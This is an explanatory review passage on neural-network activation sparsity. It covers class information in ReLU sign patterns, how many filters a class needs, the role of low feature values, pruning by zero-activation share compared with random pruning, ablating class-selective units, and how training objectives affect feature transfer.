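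The result also holds for images that are harder to classify than digits. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 540 networks on digits and on the photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They recorded only whether each unit in the last hidden layer was positive, which for ReLU means whether it fired. A nearest-neighbour classifier using only these patterns matched the full network's accuracy, but only if the network was wide and deep enough.

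These results show that the pattern contains information about the class, but not that the network uses it. To test this, Göring and colleagues changed activations in the running network. Reversing the sign of a random 20% of activations, while keeping their size, reduced accuracy to about chance. They then replaced the size of every activation with a random number and kept the original signs. ResNet-18 still classified 93–95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A fully connected ReLU network trained on photographs of house numbers lost about 36 percentage points of accuracy but stayed well above chance.

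This comparison favours the signs in two ways. In the experiment with random sizes, the researchers restored the correct signs at every layer, so the network never had to work them out from the wrong sizes. Reversing a sign is also a drastic change, because a ReLU unit that would have output 2 then outputs −2, a value ReLU never produces. The results are good evidence that ResNet-18 needs little information about sizes once it has the right pattern of signs, but they don't show that sizes are irrelevant to producing that pattern.

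In another experiment, the same group added a training penalty that pushed apart the activation patterns of images from the same class. Accuracy on the training images stayed high, but accuracy on new images dropped sharply. This suggests that images of a class need to share a pattern for the network to classify new images well.

### How many filters does a class need?

A pattern across hundreds of units could still depend on one specialist unit per class. A "grandmother cell" is neuroscientists' name for a hypothetical neuron that fires only when a person sees their grandmother. Agrawal and colleagues looked for such units among the 256 filters of AlexNet's conv-5, using image regions that each contain one labelled object. A grandmother cell for cats would have to respond strongly to nearly all cats and to little else.

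They found filters close to this standard for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most classes, even the best filters had to respond to many objects of other classes to find a modest share of the right ones. Looking only at the images that excite a filter most would miss this problem, because a filter's ten strongest responses may all be to cats even if it doesn't respond to most other cats.

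To count how many filters a class needs, Agrawal and colleagues trained a linear classifier on all 256 filters and ranked them by the size of their weights. They then trained new classifiers on only the top one, two, three, five and so on. The table shows how many filters it took to reach a given share of the full performance for six of the 20 classes.

| Share of full performance | Person | Cat | Car | Bird | Cow | Sofa |
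|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| 90% | 15 | 20 | 30 | 80 | 100 | 100 |

Agrawal and colleagues report that most classes reach the 90% level with around 30 to 40 filters. The median over the 20 classes is 40, but nine classes needed more than 40. These figures are upper estimates because the experiment skipped many filter counts. For birds, 80 filters were enough and 50 were not, but the experiment did not test 60.

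The classes also relied on different filters. For each of the 20 classes, the researchers listed the 50 filters, out of 256, with the largest weights. Two random lists of this size would share about a fifth of their filters. The real lists overlapped little, and mostly between related classes. Still, the 20 lists have 1,000 entries in total, so the average filter appears on about four of them. A conv-5 filter is usually useful for several classes, but not all.

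The ranking used the size of each weight and ignored its sign, so a filter could rank high because its activation is evidence against the class and its inactivity is evidence for it.

### Silence as a mark of a class

Garcia-Gasulla, Parés and colleagues (2017), in *On the Behavior of Convolutional Nets for Feature Extraction*, measured how often a feature's low values mark a class. They recorded 12,416 features from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet for each image in 11 datasets. The features were the average of each of the 4,224 convolutional filters' maps and the output of each of the 8,192 units in two fully connected layers. For each feature and class, they compared the feature's values on images of that class with those on all other images in the dataset.

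Their measure is a version of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, over all cut-offs, between the shares of two groups that lie at or below the cut-off. Suppose a feature takes the values 0, 0, 1 and 2 on four images of a class, and 1, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8 on eight images from other classes. At a cut-off of 2, the shares are 100% of the class and 12.5% of the other images, a gap of 87.5 percentage points. The gap is 62.5 points at a cut-off of 1 and 75 points at 3. No other cut-off gives a larger gap than 2 does, so the statistic is 0.875.

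Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues add a sign, which is positive if the feature tends to be higher in the class and negative if it tends to be lower. The example therefore scores −0.875. A score of 0 means the feature has the same distribution inside and outside the class. At 1 or −1, a single cut-off perfectly separates the class from everything else.

With few images per class, large gaps can arise by chance. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the labels, keeping the number of images in each class the same, and recalculated all the scores. With shuffled labels, most classes had no feature scoring above a limit between 0.1 and 0.3. With the real labels, every class had features scoring up to about 0.4, and some had features above 0.9.

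For each dataset, they then chose the positive and negative thresholds that gave the largest difference between the number of features past the threshold with real labels and the number with shuffled labels. For ImageNet, the thresholds were 0.150 and −0.121. Averaged over the 11 datasets, a class had about 3,300 more features above the positive threshold with real labels than with shuffled ones, and about 4,100 more below the negative threshold. The difference was larger for the negative threshold in ten of the 11 datasets. Low values therefore mark classes at least as often as high values do.

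These counts include many weak features. They are also hard to compare between datasets, because the thresholds depend mostly on how many images each class has. In *Feature discriminativity estimation in CNNs for transfer learning*, Gimenez-Abalos, Vilalta and colleagues (2019) found a positive threshold of 0.32 for flower photographs with 10 images per class, and 0.12 for indoor scenes with 100. A score of 0.2 would look like noise in the flower set but signal in the indoor set.

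"Silence" is also used loosely here, because a filter's average over its whole map is rarely exactly zero. A low score means that the feature is weaker than usual for the dataset. In a dataset containing only whales and clownfish, low values of a feature for orange patterns would indicate a whale. A feature for wheels would be silent on both, so its score would be close to 0 and indicate neither class.

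### Rare in one dataset, common in another

One unit in the second fully connected layer of VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, seems to respond to colourful flying animals on branches. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues inferred this from the ImageNet photographs that activated it most. On a dataset of 200 bird species, it had some of the most negative scores of any feature: −0.89 for the gadwall (a duck), −0.87 for the brown pelican, and −0.86 for both the white pelican and Heermann's gull. All four live on water or coasts and have dull colours.

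A score of −0.89 means that, at some cut-off, the unit exceeds the cut-off on at least 89% of the photographs of other species and on at most 11% of the gadwall photographs. At that cut-off, the unit is dense on the bird dataset. But only a small minority of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are birds, so the unit should respond strongly to few ImageNet photographs. A unit that fired on 90% of bird photographs and on nothing else would, with the same weights, have a lifetime density of 90% on the bird dataset and 5.4% on a collection in which 6% of the photographs show birds.

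The scores also constrain how often a feature can fire. With 200 equally common classes, a strong marker by presence, with a score of 0.9 for some class, exceeds the relevant cut-off on at most about 10% of all images. A strong marker by absence, with a score of −0.9, exceeds it on at least about 90%. Keeping only the rarely firing features would therefore discard every strong marker by absence.

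Even a strong marker is a poor detector on its own. The feature that gadwalls lack could also be missing from up to 11% of the photographs of other species. At 11%, those photographs would outnumber the gadwall photographs by about 22 to 1. This is consistent with the AlexNet finding that most classes need dozens of filters.

Strongly negative scores are more likely in a dataset of similar classes, such as bird species or flowers, because many features appear in nearly all of its images. In a dataset of varied classes, few features appear in all but one or two classes.

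In a companion paper, *An Out-of-the-box Full-network Embedding for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), Garcia-Gasulla, Moreno and colleagues tested whether a classifier could use both high and low feature values. They measured how many standard deviations each feature was from its average over the dataset. Values above 0.15 became 1, values below −0.25 became −1, and the rest became 0. A feature that is on for nearly every image therefore mostly gets a 0, and the same bird gets a different code in a dataset of cars than in a dataset of birds.

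The table compares the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the three-valued code with that of one trained on the exact values.

| Dataset | Exact values | −1, 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 78.7% | 81.5% |
| Bird species | 61.6% | 63.6% |
| Flowers | 91.9% | 91.3% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| Dog breeds | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| Caltech-101 objects | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Textures | 68.6% | 72.3% |
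| Wood knots | 84.0% | 86.2% |

The three-valued code did better on five datasets, equally well on one and slightly worse on two. Again, exact activation strengths were not needed as long as the code recorded whether a value was unusual for the dataset. The comparison doesn't show how much the low values help, because both versions include them.

### Firing because something is missing

A unit may be quiet on photographs of gadwalls because nothing in them excites it or because something in them suppresses it. For example, a unit with a positive weight from a detector of collie fur and a negative weight from a detector of Leonberger snouts (the Leonberger is another large dog) fires most when the fur is present and the snout is absent.

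Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, tested how common such suppression is in networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most, pasted a small patch into a random corner of each, and measured the activation again. Some patches were random, and others came from the images that had activated the channel least.

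| Patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |

Random patches lowered the average activation by about a tenth, while the least activating patches lowered it by 68% in VGG-19 and 83% in ResNet-50. The main object was still in the picture, so the drop shows that the added patterns suppressed the channels, whose high activations had depended partly on those patterns being absent.

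Hesse and colleagues examined channels that were important for particular classes and often found that patterns from closely related classes suppressed them. For example, a channel that responded to Border Collies responded less when the input also contained parts of a Leonberger. These cases suggest that the absence of a pattern is most useful for telling similar classes apart. The researchers inspected them by eye, however, so the cases don't show how much of the network's accuracy depends on suppression.

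### Class averages instead of single units

If dozens of filters together identify a class, the signal might be better described as a direction across many units. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026) uses the direction of each class's average activations. Its classifier scales each class average to length 1, takes the dot product of each with an image's activations, and picks the class with the highest result.

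The direction of a class's average activation can separate classes even when every unit is dense. Suppose two units give (4, 3) for a cat and (3, 4) for a dog in a dim photograph, and up to twice as much in a bright one. Both units fire on every image. The first gives between 4 and 8 for cats and between 3 and 6 for dogs, so its value alone doesn't reliably separate them. Scaled to unit length, the class averages are (0.8, 0.6) for cats and (0.6, 0.8) for dogs. The dim cat's dot product is 5.0 with the cat average and 4.8 with the dog average. Brightness multiplies both scores by the same factor, so the cat score stays higher.

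The researchers' main example was DINOv3 ViT-7B, a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters. The class-average classifier reached 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using 4,096 activations per image. To find where the errors came from, the researchers changed how the activations varied within each class. They subtracted the class average from each image's activations, rotated the differences, and added the average back. Each class had its own random rotation, which was the same for all its images.

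The rotation preserves the class averages, the distances between images of the same class and the overall spread of each class. It changes only the directions in which the images deviate from their class average. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%. The same experiment raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, from 81.4% to 100%, so the effect is not specific to transformers.

An image can be misclassified if it deviates unusually far from its class average, towards a rival class and away from its own. With class averages scaled to length 1, an image exactly at its class average scores 1 for its own class and, on average, about 0.29 for its strongest rival, a margin of 0.71. Images typically deviate from their class average by a length of 1.5. If these deviations pointed in random directions in the 4,096-dimensional space, only about 1.5/√4096 = 0.02 would fall along any one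 class's direction, far too little to close the margin. In the trained model, the deviations are about 0.18 along the strongest rival's direction and 0.36 along the class's own, so unusually large ones can close it.

So the errors arise because a leopard photograph that differs from the average leopard tends to differ in the direction of the average jaguar or cheetah. The distance between class averages and the spread within each class don't explain the errors, since the rotation changed neither. The experiment explains the errors but doesn't provide a way to improve a classifier, because one has to know an image's class to choose its rotation.

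The deviations from the class averages also contain useful signal, which the rotation destroys. When Avidan and colleagues enlarged the deviations without limit, so that the averages no longer mattered, accuracy was still 39%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. After rotation, it fell to chance. In 93% of classes, images vary more along their own class's direction than along any other class's. Accuracy averaged 87.4% in those classes and 60.1% in the rest.

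Only a few rival classes matter for each class. Among about 1,300 photographs of a class, one rival was the strongest for more than half, and about 14 of the 999 rivals accounted for 90%. The number was nearly the same for ConvNeXt-L. The top rivals for leopards included the snow leopard, jaguar and cheetah. Those for king crabs included other crabs and plates, which often appear in the same pictures.

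Avidan and colleagues call this a sparse code, but it is sparse only in how many class directions affect a decision. Each direction is a weighted sum of all the units, as in the cat and dog example, so a decision can depend on a few directions even if every unit fires on every image.

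## What happens when rarely firing units are removed?

Researchers delete units and record how much worse the network gets, because measuring the information in a layer doesn't show which units the network could do without. Engineers also delete units to make networks smaller and faster, which they call pruning. Many of them take a unit that is mostly zero to be redundant, which is the opposite of how the arguments for sparse features interpret sparsity.

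### Network trimming

Hu and colleagues built a pruning method that uses APoZ, the share of a unit's outputs that are zero. They argued that a unit with mostly zero outputs adds very little to the sums in the next layer.

Their method, network trimming, starts by measuring the APoZ of every unit in a few chosen layers. It deletes each unit whose APoZ is more than one standard deviation above its layer's mean, along with the unit's connections. The smaller network then trains further from its remaining weights, and the cycle repeats. If APoZ followed a normal distribution, each round would delete about 16% of the units in each chosen layer.

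Hu and colleagues first trimmed two layers of VGG-16, the last convolutional layer (conv5-3) and the first fully connected layer (fc6). These layers contain about 100 million of the network's 138 million weights. The table shows top-1 accuracy, the share of ImageNet photographs for which the network's top prediction is correct.

| Units in conv5-3 | Units in fc6 | Before retraining | After retraining |
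|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4,096 | 68.36% | no retraining |
| 488 | 3,477 | 64.09% | 71.17% |
| 451 | 2,937 | 66.77% | 71.08% |
| 430 | 2,479 | 68.67% | 71.06% |
| 420 | 2,121 | 69.53% | 71.05% |
| 400 | 1,787 | 68.58% | 70.64% |
| 390 | 1,513 | 69.29% | 70.44% |

After six rounds, the network had lost about 61% of its weights and was two points more accurate than the original.

Trimming more layers at once reduced accuracy far more. Hu and colleagues trimmed four groups of layers together (the last two convolutional blocks and both large fully connected layers). Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the first five guesses, fell from 88.4% to 46.7%. Retraining raised it to 89.6%. After two more rounds it was 87.6%, slightly below the original.

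### Were the deleted units redundant?

The gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the pruned units were useless, because every pruned network got extra training and the original got none. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) adapted VGG-16 to classify 200 species of birds and reached 72.2% accuracy. Another 128,000 training steps without any pruning raised accuracy to about 75%, a gain as large as the one in the table.

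The accuracies before retraining are more informative. Each round started from the previous round's retrained network, and removing units lowered that network's accuracy by 4.3 and 4.4 points in the first two rounds and by 1.4 to 2.5 points in later rounds. The first cut removed only 24 of the 512 units in conv5-3 and 619 of the 4,096 in fc6. These units contributed to accuracy, although the remaining ones could make up for the loss after more training.

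The trimming rule is also relative to each layer. Units in conv5-3 output zero 93% of the time on average, so a unit that outputs zero 90% of the time fires more often than average there. A fixed cut-off at 90% would have removed at least 164 of the layer's 512 units, and probably most of them. All the information that VGG-16 uses to classify an image passes through this layer, so units that are mostly zero must carry much of it.

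APoZ ignores how strongly a unit fires, so it can also be a poor guide to which units matter. Suppose one unit fires at 5% of positions with strength 20, and another fires at every position with strength 0.5. The first has an APoZ of 95%, but its average output is 1, twice that of the second. The second has an APoZ of 0%, but because its output is constant, an engineer could delete it and add a constant to the next layer's biases without changing the network's output.

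One experiment by Hu and colleagues casts doubt on their view that mostly-zero units are a sign that a layer is too wide. They trained a small network on handwritten digits. Its first fully connected layer had 500 units, and 33 of them had an average percentage of zeros (APoZ) above 90%. When they trained the network from scratch with 303 units in that layer, 32 units were above 90%, and accuracy barely changed (99.18% compared with 99.31%). If excess width caused the mostly-zero units, the narrower layer should have had far fewer.

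### Ranking units by the damage their removal causes

Molchanov and colleagues tested pruning criteria more directly. They removed a network's convolutional units one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal changed the loss (the error that training minimises). They then checked how closely criteria that need less computation reproduced this ranking.

The table gives Spearman's rank correlation within layers, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. "Firing share" is the share of activations above zero, so a positive correlation means that units with more zeros tend to matter less. The last criterion multiplies each activation by the slope of the loss with respect to it, which estimates how much the loss would change if the activation were set to zero.

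| Network and task | Firing share | Mean activation | Size of weights | Activation × slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

On the bird and flower tasks, units with more zeros tended to matter less, but mean activation, which also reflects how strongly a unit fires, always predicted importance better. On ImageNet, how often a unit fired did not predict its importance, possibly because the bird and flower networks had first learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A unit that responds to wheels would be inactive and useless on bird photographs, but on ImageNet it would be inactive on most photographs and still useful for the rest. Only one network was tested on ImageNet,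 so the difference could have other causes.

Ranking units by the damage their removal causes also favors units that fire often. Setting a unit's map to zero can't change the network's answer for an image where the whole map is already zero. Removing a unit that fires on 1% of images can therefore change at most 1% of the answers, even if the network needs that unit for every one of those images. A positive correlation between how often units fire and how much damage their removal causes therefore doesn't show that rarely firing units have less effect when they fire.

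Comparing layers gives a different result from comparing units within a layer. In the VGG-16 network for birds, units in layers just before a pooling step tended to matter more than units in other layers, although in the original VGG-16 those layers have the most zeros in four of the five blocks. Pooling may explain this, since it keeps the largest of four neighbouring values and so passes on a strong response at only one position.

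### Random pruning as a control

A pruning criterion is useful only if it works better than deleting units at random. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues made this comparison in *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018), using a VGG-16 with 69% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. They deleted the same share of units from every convolutional layer, starting with the last. They retrained the network briefly after each layer and for longer at the end, using a tenth of the training images. The table shows the final accuracy.

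| Criterion for deleting units | 25% deleted | 50% deleted | 75% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% |
| Highest APoZ | 64.7% | 56.4% | 42.2% |
| Lowest mean activation | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% |
| Smallest weights | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% |

Deleting the units with the most zeros gave almost the same result as deleting random units. The results differed by at most 0.7 points, and by less than 0.1 when the researchers deleted half of the units and retrained on all the data. The experiment therefore doesn't support the view that mostly-zero units are redundant, in which case deleting them should have done less harm than deleting random units, or the view that they carry most of the useful signal, in which case it should have done more.

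Retraining might hide differences between pruning methods, because the network can relearn what it lost. Mittal and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy right after pruning each layer. Random pruning did no more damage than the other methods, except in the first four layers, where deleting the units with the smallest weights did less damage.

They also retrained and tested pruned networks on only 52 of the 1,000 classes. With half of the units deleted, APoZ reached 81.1% and random pruning 82.0%. APoZ should have had an advantage, because many units should be both silent and unneeded on this narrower task. The result counts against the explanation that firing share is a good guide when a network moves to a narrower task, although retraining could have hidden an advantage here too.

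Some criteria for choosing which units to remove beat random choice. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned AlexNet on ImageNet with the activation-times-slope criterion, accuracy was 1 to 10 points higher than with random pruning for the same number of deleted units. The gap was only 0 to 4 points when they compared networks that needed the same amount of computation.

Random pruning may work well because the shape of the smaller network matters more than which units survive. Vadera and Ameen (2021), in *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks*, describe experiments by Liu and colleagues in which networks pruned by whole channels performed as well when trained from new random weights as when they kept their old ones. If shape does matter more, successful pruning is weak evidence about whether the deleted units were useful to the original network.

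### Newer pruning criteria

Recent work suggests that firing frequency identifies units that hardly fire, but is a poor way to choose among the others. *Activation-Energy Pruning for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) compared pruning by spike count alone with pruning by spike count multiplied by weight size. On CIFAR-100, the two were statistically indistinguishable up to 30% pruning, but the combined score did better beyond that. On N-MNIST, a spiking version of the MNIST handwritten digits, spike count alone reached 91.6% accuracy with 80% pruned, while the combined score reached 98.4%. At that level the method has to choose among neurons that do fire, and spike count alone ignores the size of the weights on their connections.

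Other methods look for units that duplicate one another. *SPRUNN* (2026) measures the distance between each filter and all the others in its layer, and prunes those that are similar. It preserved accuracy better than two other similarity measures and a criterion based on weight size when half of the filters were deleted from two small ResNets. Similarity is closer than firing rate to the ordinary meaning of "redundant", since a filter is redundant if others do the same job, however often it fires.

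The best criterion may also differ between layers. *Loss-Aware Automatic Selection of Structured Pruning Criteria for Deep Neural Network Acceleration* (2025) presents a method that chooses a criterion for each layer. The method used a mixture of criteria to pick which units to delete, and it cut the computation in three ResNets by more than half.

### Removing class-selective units

One reason to value rare firing is that it may indicate a specific feature. Researchers have tested more directly whether specific units matter by removing the units most specific to one class. They usually measure specificity with the class selectivity index, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares a unit's mean response to its strongest class with its mean response to the others. The index doesn't measure how often a unit fires, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about rarely firing units.

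*On the importance of single directions for generalization* compared each unit's selectivity with the increase in test loss after silencing it. In a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, so silencing more selective units did hardly more harm. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so silencing more selective units tended to do less harm. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, silencing highly selective units did no more harm than silencing others.

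Setting units to zero did less damage than fixing them at their average value. This may be because these units often output zero but may rarely output their average value.

### Damage that average accuracy hides

A unit can be essential for one class and still look unimportant on average. Suppose a network distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes, and only one class depends on a particular unit. If deleting the unit lowers accuracy on that class from 100% to 0%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. A unit whose removal lowers accuracy by 0.2 points in every class would look twice as important, although removing it would barely affect any one class.

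*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* found this pattern in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Deleting a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. These two classes account for about half of the overall drop. Deleting a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

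More than half of the units in the fifth convolutional layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when deleted individually. Deleting more selective units caused larger drops in the worst-affected class but smaller drops in overall accuracy, consistent with the earlier study. Deleting the ten units that mattered most for a class cut its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while deleting random units had a negligible effect.

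The largest accuracy drop among 365 classes will tend to look large even for an unremarkable unit, because the predictions for a few borderline images can change in any class. To check for this, the researchers rotated the layer's axes at random and deleted the resulting directions one at a time. The largest class drops were smaller than those for the original units, so the units do specialise more than arbitrary directions.

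Averaging accuracy across classes can't fully explain the negative correlation on CIFAR-10, though. The dataset has only ten classes, so removing a unit that one class depended on completely could lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points, which would be easy to detect. Selective units in that network do seem to have mattered less, at least in the early layers.

Class-specific damage also occurs in networks that process sound. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) silenced 22 neurons that an audio model used for both angry and happy speech. Accuracy fell on these two emotions and changed only slightly on other classes. Silencing random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that removing 10% or 25% of the filters in a layer of VGG-19 improved accuracy for some classes.

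### Training networks to be more or less selective

Deleting a unit shows how a network performs without something it had learned to rely on, but not whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added the average selectivity index of all units to the training objective. A negative weight on this term discourages selectivity, and a positive weight encourages it.

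In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the extra term used to lower selectivity, and it fell when selectivity went below 0.10. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 20, almost to zero.

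Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at a strong setting ResNet-18's accuracy dropped to about 25%. Rare firing wasn't the cause, because accuracy in ResNet-20 had already fallen by 5 points while most units still responded to over 80% of images. Some units in that network did die, so Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with leaky ReLU, which prevents this by passing on a fraction of each negative sum. Accuracy still collapsed, even though no units died.

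These experiments are therefore strong evidence that networks don't need many class-selective units to classify well. They provide little evidence about rare firing, because nearly all units in the ResNet-18 networks were active on nearly every image, however selective they were.

A network might also keep its selectivity but spread it across combinations of units, where the index can't detect it. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective directions they could find. These directions also became less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. Class-specific signals therefore remained available near the output, even though single units no longer carried them.

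Selectivity may matter more in some layers, and at some points in training, than others. When Leavitt and Morcos discouraged it only in the last three layers, ResNet-20 became less accurate and ResNet-18 gained less than half a point, so most of the benefit of discouraging it came from the early layers. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) concluded that selective units are important during the first passes through the training data. A trained network might therefore perform well without units that were important during training.

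## Do sparser features transfer better to new tasks?

Deleting a unit shows whether a network needs it for the task it was trained on. But people also reuse trained networks for other tasks, and a feature that adds little to classifying ImageNet photographs may matter for telling car models apart. If rare firing indicates that a feature is useful, networks with sparse activations should transfer well.

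### One network, nine training objectives

Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine objectives, eight times each. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on the last pooled activations to classify images from eight other datasets, whose classes included 196 car models, 101 dishes, 397 kinds of scene and 37 breeds of cat and dog.

Softmax cross-entropy, the standard objective, applies a softmax to the final layer's class scores and penalises a low probability for the correct class. Logit normalisation rescales each image's vector of scores to a fixed length before the softmax. Cosine softmax computes each score from the angle between the image's activation vector and the class's weight vector, so the lengths of these vectors don't affect the score. Squared error penalises the squared distance between the scores and fixed targets, here 60 for the correct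 class and 0 for all others.

The table compares these four objectives. The second column gives the share of pooled values that are non-zero on ImageNet images, and the last four columns give the probes' accuracy.

| Objective | Non-zero values | ImageNet accuracy | Cars | Food | Scenes | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 92.8% | 77.0% | 60.3% | 74.6% | 62.0% | 92.0% |
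| Logit normalisation | under 25% | 77.8% | 45.4% | 66.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% |
| Cosine softmax | under 25% | 77.9% | 36.7% | 62.0% | 55.0% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | under 25% | 77.2% | 15.3% | 39.8% | 39.9% | 84.7% |

The densest features transferred best. Softmax cross-entropy had the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the nine objectives but came first, or tied for first, on seven of the eight new datasets. On the eighth, pet breeds, several other objectives did slightly better. The five objectives missing from the table reached between 48.3% and 56.1% on cars.

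The ranking also holds without the linear probe. A nearest-neighbour classifier on the same activations reached 28.9% on cars with the softmax cross-entropy network and 24.1%, 19.0% and 9.1% with the three sparse networks. Inception v3, a convolutional network without residual connections, gave a similar ranking. In a test on 22,431 chest X-rays, which look very different from ImageNet photographs, softmax features led on four of five conditions and tied for first on the other.

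These densities were measured after pooling, which raises density, and on ImageNet images. A feature that is rare in ImageNet may be common in a set of car photographs, so the comparison is between networks that are sparse or dense on their original task.

### Class separation

Kornblith and colleagues don't blame sparsity for the poor transfer. Their explanation is that the alternative objectives pull images of the same class closer together, which erases differences that a new task may need. They measure this with an index of class separation,

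R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance between all images).

The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their activation vectors. The index is 0 if images of the same class are as far apart as any other images, and 1 if the activation vectors of all images in a class point in the same direction.

Suppose a network that has learned to tell cars from dogs is reused to tell red things from blue ones. The table shows four invented layers and their activations for four images.

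| Layer | Red car | Blue car | Red dog | Blue dog | Density | Class separation | Can a probe find the colour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a unit for red | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 50% | 0.71 | Yes |
| Unit for red is dead | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 33% | 1 | No |
| Dense, same for each class | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 100% | 1 | No |
| One unit per image | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 25% | 0.33 | Yes |

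In the top layer, the two cars have a cosine of 0.71, so their distance is 0.29. The average distance is 0.146 within classes and 0.511 over all pairs of images. Both averages include each image's zero distance to itself. The class separation index is therefore 1 − 0.146/0.511 = 0.71. When the unit for red stops activating, the layer becomes sparser and the classes separate perfectly, but the layer no longer represents colour. In this way, greater class separation could make a network both sparser and less transferable.

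The other two layers show that denser activations do not always separate the classes better. A layer can lose information about colour even if every unit fires on every image, and the sparsest layer in the table keeps that information.

In the real networks, class separation was 0.35 for softmax cross-entropy, 0.52 for logit normalisation, 0.64 for cosine softmax and 0.85 for squared error. Across all nine objectives, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

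The nine objectives differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied class separation within a single objective, cosine softmax, by changing its temperature, the constant that divides each cosine. At a temperature of 0.01, a class whose cosine is 0.1 higher than a rival's scores 10 points higher, which makes it about 22,000 times as probable. At 0.08, the same gap makes it only 3.5 times as probable. A network trained at a high temperature can therefore become confident only by pushing the classes far apart. The last column of the next table averages the accuracies on the eight new datasets.

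| Temperature | Class separation | ImageNet accuracy | Cars | Average transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.236 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 76.0% |
| 0.03 | 0.475 | 77.5% | 51.8% | 72.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.634 | 77.6% | 38.6% | 67.0% |
| 0.08 | 0.770 | 77.6% | 25.7% | 58.9% |

Between temperatures of 0.05 and 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed the same while transfer accuracy fell by 8 points. Networks that perform equally well on their original task can therefore differ greatly in how useful their features are for other tasks.

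Class separation does help when the new task uses the old classes. Kornblith and colleagues replaced the networks' final layers and trained the new ones on 40,000 further ImageNet images. Features learned with softmax cross-entropy then did worst, and features with greater class separation did much better. The same effect probably explains the results on pet breeds, because 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Matching an ImageNet classifier's predictions to pet breeds gives 71.2% accuracy, compared with 4.0% for car models, none of which are ImageNet classes.

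### Is sparsity a cause or a by-product?

None of these experiments varied sparsity alone. Changing the objective changed both density and class separation, and changing the temperature may have done the same. The −0.93 correlation also comes from only nine objectives.

Class separation may not be the whole explanation. Logit normalisation separates the classes less than an extra penalty on the final layer's weights (0.57) or a penalty on large scores (0.60). Yet its features did worse than theirs on cars (45.4% against 50.3% and 48.3%) and food (66.3% against 70.6% and 68.1%). In Inception v3, its average over the eight datasets was also lower (70.2% against 72.6% and 71.6%). The three objectives that left under 25% of values non-zero had the worst average transfer, but logit normalisation would rank in the middle on class separation alone. Sparsity might therefore do some harm itself, or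 it might reflect some other loss of information that the class separation index misses.

Low class separation doesn't guarantee better transfer either. Cosine softmax at a temperature of 0.01 separated the classes less than softmax cross-entropy did (0.24 against 0.35), but both averaged 76% on the new datasets.

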